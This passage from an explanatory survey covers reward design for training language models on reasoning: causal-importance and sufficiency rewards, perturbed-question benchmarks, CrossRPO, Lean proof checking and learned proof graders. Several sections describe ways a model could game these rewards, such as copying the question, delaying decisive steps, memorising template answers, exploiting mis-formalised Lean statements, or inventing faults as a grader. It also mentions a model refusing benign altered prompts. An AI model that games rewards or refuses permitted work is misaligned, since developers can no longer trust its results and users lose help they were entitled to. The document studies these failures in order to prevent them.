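Rubrics and FAPO judge what the model writes, but a model may write sound reasoning without using it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* addresses this by using its two measures, causal importance and sufficiency, as rewards. Causal importance is high if truncating the reasoning changes the answer. Sufficiency is 1 if another model, given the reasoning, reaches the same answer with and without the question.

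The researchers added one of these scores at a time to the reward for a correct answer. To save computation, they cut the reasoning at ten points rather than after every token. Adding either score generally improved both scores, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the correct-answer reward alone. Where the untrained model could hardly solve a task, the extra reward did not reliably help it find correct answers, because it contained no information about how to solve the task.

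A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the other model would no longer need to see it. The researchers checked for this with a stricter test that removed any restatement of the question, and sufficiency still improved. GPT-4o-mini supplied the sufficiency reward and was also the main judge of sufficiency in testing, so the rise in causal importance is useful additional evidence because measuring it requires no outside judge.

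The causal importance reward may also have a loophole. The score is higher the longer the answer stays unlikely, so a model could raise its score by leaving the decisive step until the end. The researchers do not report this, and they found that the trained models wrote more of the intermediate steps needed for the task.

Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. At the weight the researchers preferred, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns the same total as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. These rewards encourage a model to base its answers on reasons that others can follow, but only the answer check discourages bad reasons, and only when they lead to wrong answers.

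### A few examples first

The same researchers also showed the model good reasoning before RLVR. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which ordinary RLVR had left both measures near zero, and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write explanations as if teaching a student. The small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to imitate the explanations without the final answers, then went through RLVR with the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

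| Explanations imitated | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even a handful of explanations made a large difference. With more, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. On a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model had previously described the operations only in general terms. After imitating 64 explanations and training with RLVR, it wrote out the grid after each change.

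This fits the view that RLVR mainly re-weights what a model already does. If the model sometimes writes out intermediate steps that help it find the right answer, the outcome reward can make those steps more common. Uesato and colleagues also found that a model made few reasoning mistakes when it imitated human solutions before training on final answers. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit of a process reward from a few good examples, without giving the model a judge to exploit.

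### Regret over wrong causes

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) propose penalising a model for wrong beliefs about causes even when its answers are right. Suppose a model believes that eating ice cream causes sunburn. It will correctly predict more sunburn on days when people buy more ice cream, because both happen in hot weather. But it will wrongly predict more sunburn if someone gives away ice cream on a cloudy day. Epistemic regret measures the gap between the effects a model predicts for such interventions and the actual effects.

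In a computer simulation with this structure, a learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% confident in the false cause. A learner that also recorded the results of interventions reduced its confidence in that cause to 1% within about 50 rounds. The second learner had evidence the first lacked, so the simulation mainly shows the value of that evidence.

Chang and Geng tested whether criticism of causal reasoning helps already trained models correct their answers, but they have not trained a language model with this penalty. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo "Are you sure?" about questions it had got wrong, it corrected 31.4% of those answers. With criticism of its causal reasoning, it corrected 90.5%. However, that criticism drew on the benchmark's own explanation and told the model that it was wrong.

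In a fairer test, a judge saw only the scenario and the model's reasoning. After the judge's criticism, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its answers, compared with 34.5% when the criticism avoided causal terms. This is some evidence that a judge can find faulty causal reasoning without knowing the answer. No one has tested whether a model would reason better after training on such a judge's verdicts.

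### Where there is no answer key

Most of the judges described so far worked on mathematics, where the developer knows the right answer and can discard problems on which the judge's own answer is wrong. In many other fields, the judge would have to decide by itself whether an argument is good.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, models had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher and 50% for a coin toss.

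With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. Choosing between proposals is also harder than finding an invalid step, because experts disagree about which research is promising and may be wrong.

A judge's strictness can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has models judge whether research proposals are sound and scores their verdicts against experts' verdicts. With ordinary instructions, an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also about a quarter of the sound ones.

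A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful in training if its errors were random, because good proposals would receive more reward than bad ones on average. But when the judge is a language model, its errors are likely to follow patterns, such as a preference for confident writing or familiar ideas. A model trained on its verdicts could learn those patterns, and without an answer key the developer could not easily notice.

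## Varied questions and machine-checked proofs

A developer who distrusts judges of reasoning can keep rewarding outcomes but require ones that are harder to reach by luck. The model might have to solve several versions of the same problem or write a proof that a computer can check.

### The same problem with different numbers

Method-relative safety depends on whether the same method would give true answers to similar questions, and a developer can test this by asking the model some of them. Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts contain sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. The odds that a rollout's reasoning is sound start at 1 to 4, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. One right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning from 20% to 69%, two raise it to 95%, and three raise it to more than 99%.

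This assumes that the model reasons the same way on every version and that each version is an independent test. Blind guesses are roughly independent across versions, but a shortcut may work on all of them or on none. The table uses the earlier example, in which 30% of rollouts were sound attempts (right 70% of the time), 60% were guesses (right 10% of the time) and 10% used a shortcut (right 95% of the time). It assumes that the shortcut is right only 10% of the time when the feature it relies on is missing.

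| What the developer knows | Sound attempt | Guess | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| Three right answers, feature present each time | 54% | under 1% | 45% |
| Three right answers, feature missing twice | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

If three versions of a question all contain the feature that a shortcut relies on, correct answers to all three rule out guessing but make it more likely that the model used the shortcut. The new versions have to break the suspected link between the feature and the correct answer. For example, a model that simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits will get both 16/64 and 19/95 right, but it will get 13/39 wrong.

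If a model is rewarded only for solving every version, honest slips also lose the reward more often. A sound approach that is right 70% of the time will solve three versions in a row only 34% of the time.

### Tests with altered questions

Researchers first used altered questions to test finished models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than on the typical altered set, which suggests that some models' training data included the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, however, the drop from the original problems to the altered ones was negligible.

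Irrelevant details caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models had learned to turn such remarks into subtractions, and concluded that the language models of the time could not reason formally about mathematics. That conclusion was too broad even for 2024, since a model that misreads one kind of remark may still reason well about other problems.

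In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple and a hard variation of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, with as few edits as possible. The method that solves the original problem still works on the simple variation but not on the hard one. The model o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple variations and 78.5% of the hard ones.

One of the originals asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is 1/36, because the person in the middle seat must be the one chosen second, which is true of only a third of the orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of its 20 attempts, and in some of the others it treated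 the new condition as the old one.

The hard versions are harder than the originals, so the drop is not a measure of luck. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to methods or assumptions carried over from the original problem. Even these errors do not show that the model's answers to the originals were lucky, because a method can be safe on the problems it suits. They do show that the model could not always tell where its method stopped working, which matters to a developer who doesn't know what users will ask.

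### All the versions or most of them?

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) tested models on several versions of each competition problem, usually five. Their strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version, while their loose score is the average over versions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B and for DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after RLVR training on mathematics.

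| Test | Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | Before RLVR | 33.4% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| AMC 2023 | After RLVR | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Before RLVR | 8.8% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| AIME 2024 | After RLVR | 51.7% | 50.9% | 29.8% |

The researchers emphasise the fall from the original score to the strict one and conclude that some reinforcement learning methods teach superficial rules. But on AIME 2024 the trained model did almost as well on the average altered version as on the originals. Its strict score is lower mainly because it requires five successes instead of one. If the model's chance of success had been the same 50.9% on every version of every problem, its strict score would have been only about 3%.

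The changes down the table's columns favor outcome rewards. Although RLVR rewarded one answer at a time, the share of AMC problems that the model could solve in every version rose from 3.1% to 69.8%. Blind guessing cannot explain an increase that large, but a shortcut that works on every version could explain some of it.

Some of the altered problems allow such shortcuts. One asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3. The template changes both slopes together so that the angle is always 45 degrees, and a model that had memorised "45" would pass. In another, two cyclists set out towards each other from cities 45 miles apart. Their speeds change but always add up to 30 miles per hour, so multiplying the first cyclist's speed by 1.5 always gives the right distance. Huang and colleagues prevented the first of these shortcuts by requiring every new version to have a new answer.

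Newer models handle altered questions better. On AMC 2023, four leading 2025 models had strict scores between 93.4% and 98.8%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. It found that leading models were largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. The accuracy of open models, however, fell by up to 54% on average.

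### Training on altered questions

If altered questions expose a model's bad habits in a test, they should also stop an outcome reward from reinforcing those habits in training. A program can make up new problems, as RandomCalculation does for arithmetic, but altering an existing word problem takes more care. In *AdaR*, Lai, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each worked solution into a short program and replace the numbers in the question with variables. They then changed each number by up to 500% and ran the program to get the new answer.

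Random changes can produce nonsense, such as a request to choose 20 items from a set of 10. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the program gave the right answer for the original numbers and the same answer as a separate mathematical model for the new ones.

They first trained each model to imitate the original solutions to 9,000 problems, then applied RLVR to one altered version of each, so that a memorised solution would usually earn no reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 66.6% across nine tests, compared with 56.9% after ordinary RLVR on 9,000 different problems. The gains were much smaller for DeepSeekMath-7B (2.1 points) and Llama3-8B (3.4 points). Qwen2.5-Math-7B's larger gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's score on one test also rose by 21 points when a coin toss decided its rewards. *AbstRaL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models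 to reason about the abstract form of a problem, and also reports smaller drops on altered school problems.

When the answer is itself a rule, the developer can test it twice without asking the model again. Helff and colleagues did this by renaming the trains and cars in their puzzles. Some of GPT-5's answers had the form of a general rule but only listed particular cars, so that a train went east if it carried the first car, or the second, and so on. A judge who checked only the form might have approved these answers, but they failed when the cars were renamed.

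### Rewarding the whole set

Lai and colleagues rewarded each altered question separately. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for solving every version. It trained models to answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in on small details. One set has three photographs of a woman in a street, identical except that she holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. Several models answered "smartphone" every time, because that is what people usually hold up in the street.

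Rewarding the model for zooming in would not be enough. DeepEyes, an earlier model trained partly with such rewards, zoomed in on the whole remote but then wrote that the close-up confirmed the object was a smartphone. When the researchers showed it only the close-up in a new conversation, it answered correctly.

Their method, CrossRPO, compares each rollout only with others on the same version. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let w be the product of the shares of right answers on the other versions. The advantage, before a final rescaling of the whole batch, is:

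A = (1 + 0.5w) × (c − the average of c in the other rollouts on this version)

Suppose two of four rollouts correctly identify the remote. Each scores 2/3 above the average of the other three. If the model never identifies the other two objects, w is 0 and the advantage is 2/3. If it always identifies them, w is 1 and the advantage is 1. The advantage for a correct answer can therefore be up to 50% larger when the model also identifies the other two objects.

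A model that always answers "smartphone" gets no advantage on any version, because all its rollouts on each photograph receive the same reward. Putting all the rollouts in one GRPO group would give each lucky "smartphone" an advantage of 1.41. The versions still counteract guessing if the model sometimes answers "calculator". With three guesses of "smartphone" and one of "calculator" on each photograph, every "smartphone" gains 1/3 on the first photograph and loses 1/3 on the second.

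The cancellation does not depend on the extra reward for a complete set, and the results suggest that this reward adds relatively little. At the highest resolution, the untrained model solved 34.6% of the sets when it could zoom. Training with CrossRPO raised this to 63.3%, or 58.7% without the extra reward. Standard GRPO, with a separate group for each version, reached 59.3%. GRPO did better than CrossRPO at the two lowest resolutions and, on a smaller collection of unedited photographs, at every resolution except the highest, but its model used about twice as much computation.

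The benefit of the extra reward does seem to come from the sets themselves, since most of the gain disappeared when Lin and colleagues calculated w from unrelated photographs. In a similar experiment with altered text passages, models trained with CrossRPO answered 81.9% of sets correctly, compared with 81.0% for models trained without the extra reward, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related reward, which gives more credit for a right answer about a video if the model also responds properly to an altered copy.

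### When the answer is a proof

Varied questions make a right answer stronger evidence of good reasoning, but never conclusive evidence. In mathematics, a developer can go further by asking for a proof instead of a number, so that the justification is itself the answer being graded. The reward can then depend on whether the proof passes a check in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

A person or a model first writes the statement in Lean's formal language. The proof usually consists of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be shown. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a tiny example in which a single tactic, which reverses an equality, proves that b = a from the assumption that a = b. Lean translates the tactics into a detailed proof, and its kernel, a small trusted part of the program, checks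 that proof. A language model can work through a harder proof one step at a time by reading what remains to be shown, proposing a tactic and using Lean's response to see whether it has made progress.

For reinforcement learning, the reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts the finished proof and 0 if it doesn't. The developer must also reject proofs that add their own axioms or use "sorry", a placeholder that Lean allows for missing steps. With those precautions, even a proof that the model finds by chance after a thousand failures is valid, so its conclusion doesn't depend on luck.

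Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from machine-checked proofs. According to the company's 2024 announcement, a language model translated a large collection of problems in ordinary language into formal statements, and AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs in Lean. Each verified proof reinforced the model that guided the search. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. During the contest, it also generated variations of the problems and trained on them.

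Lean can check results far beyond school competitions. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he still had small doubts about the difficult argument. Mathematicians finished a complete Lean proof in July 2022, in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. People wrote that proof, but Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who or what wrote it or how a developer trained the model that did.

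### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 and types "16/64 = 1/4". By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers, for which division discards the remainder. Both sides then equal 0, so the proof is trivial. Lean would also accept a proof of "16/64 = 1/3", or of "13/39 = 1/9", the false result of striking out the threes.

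The first of these resembles a Gettier case. The developer has a valid proof and correctly believes that the two fractions are equal, but the proof is unrelated to why they are equal. Another common mistake is to include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. If a language model writes thousands of formal statements for training, some will probably contain such mistakes, and a model that learns to look for them could earn rewards without doing the intended mathematics.

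A developer can look for faulty statements by also asking the system to prove the opposite, or by trying cases where the answer is known. If Lean accepts "16/64 = 1/3", the translation is wrong. For a famous conjecture, experts can read the statement and its definitions carefully, which takes much less work than reading the proof, but this is harder to do for millions of training problems.

A valid proof of the right statement may still explain very little. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number from 1 to 1,000, a model could have Lean check all thousand cases. It could also note that n² + n equals n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers is always even. Both proofs would earn the same reward, but the second shows why the claim is true and works for every other whole number too. People can sometimes explain the result later by finding a simpler proof.

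### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language with some symbols, and a grader that reads such proofs doesn't need them translated into Lean. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a seriously flawed one. The grader listed the faults it found in a proof and gave its own score, and it received more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

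This reward had the same weakness as any outcome reward, because the grader could give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that did not exist. The researchers trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the result. The second grader's rating of the fault lists' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the first grader's scores stayed the same.

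They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The quality of the proof determined 76% of its reward, and the quality of its self-assessment determined the other 24%. A model that wrote a hopeless proof and accurately described its faults could earn 0.24, while one that called the same proof perfect would earn nothing. If the proof was worth 0.5, the model would earn 0.62 in total for assessing it accurately and at most 0.50 for calling it perfect. The model could earn the most by finding and fixing the faults before finishing.

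As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. The researchers had the grader examine each new proof many times and had the second grader check the faults it reported. A proof got full marks if no check found a real fault, and the researchers used the results to train the next grader. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score that year was 90. It had a great deal of computing time and could keep revising a proof until it passed 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these scores do not depend on the model's own grading.

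Sixty-four checks by the same model are weaker evidence than one check by Lean's kernel. If the model does not recognise a certain kind of gap, it may miss that gap in all 64 checks, and a model trained on its verdicts may learn to leave such gaps. However, the informal grader reads the problem as people wrote it, so it avoids errors in translating it into Lean. It can also mark down a proof that omits too much, although a complete proof can still give little insight.

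### Subjects without a proof checker

Programs can also have machine-checked proofs, but only if someone writes a precise specification of what the program should do. Most subjects have no comparable form of proof. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that RLVR applies only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and that subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained heavily on mathematics or code may still fail at scientific diagnosis, legal analysis or long-term planning under uncertainty.

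Varied questions can test reasoning in some of these subjects. In a legal case, a developer could change a fact that should not affect the conclusion, such as a party's name, and then one that should, such as the date of a contract. A model that reasons well will keep its conclusion after the first change and reconsider it after the second. An expert still has to decide which facts matter and what the new conclusion should be. For a business plan or a forecast of a single election, even an expert cannot say what would have happened under different conditions.
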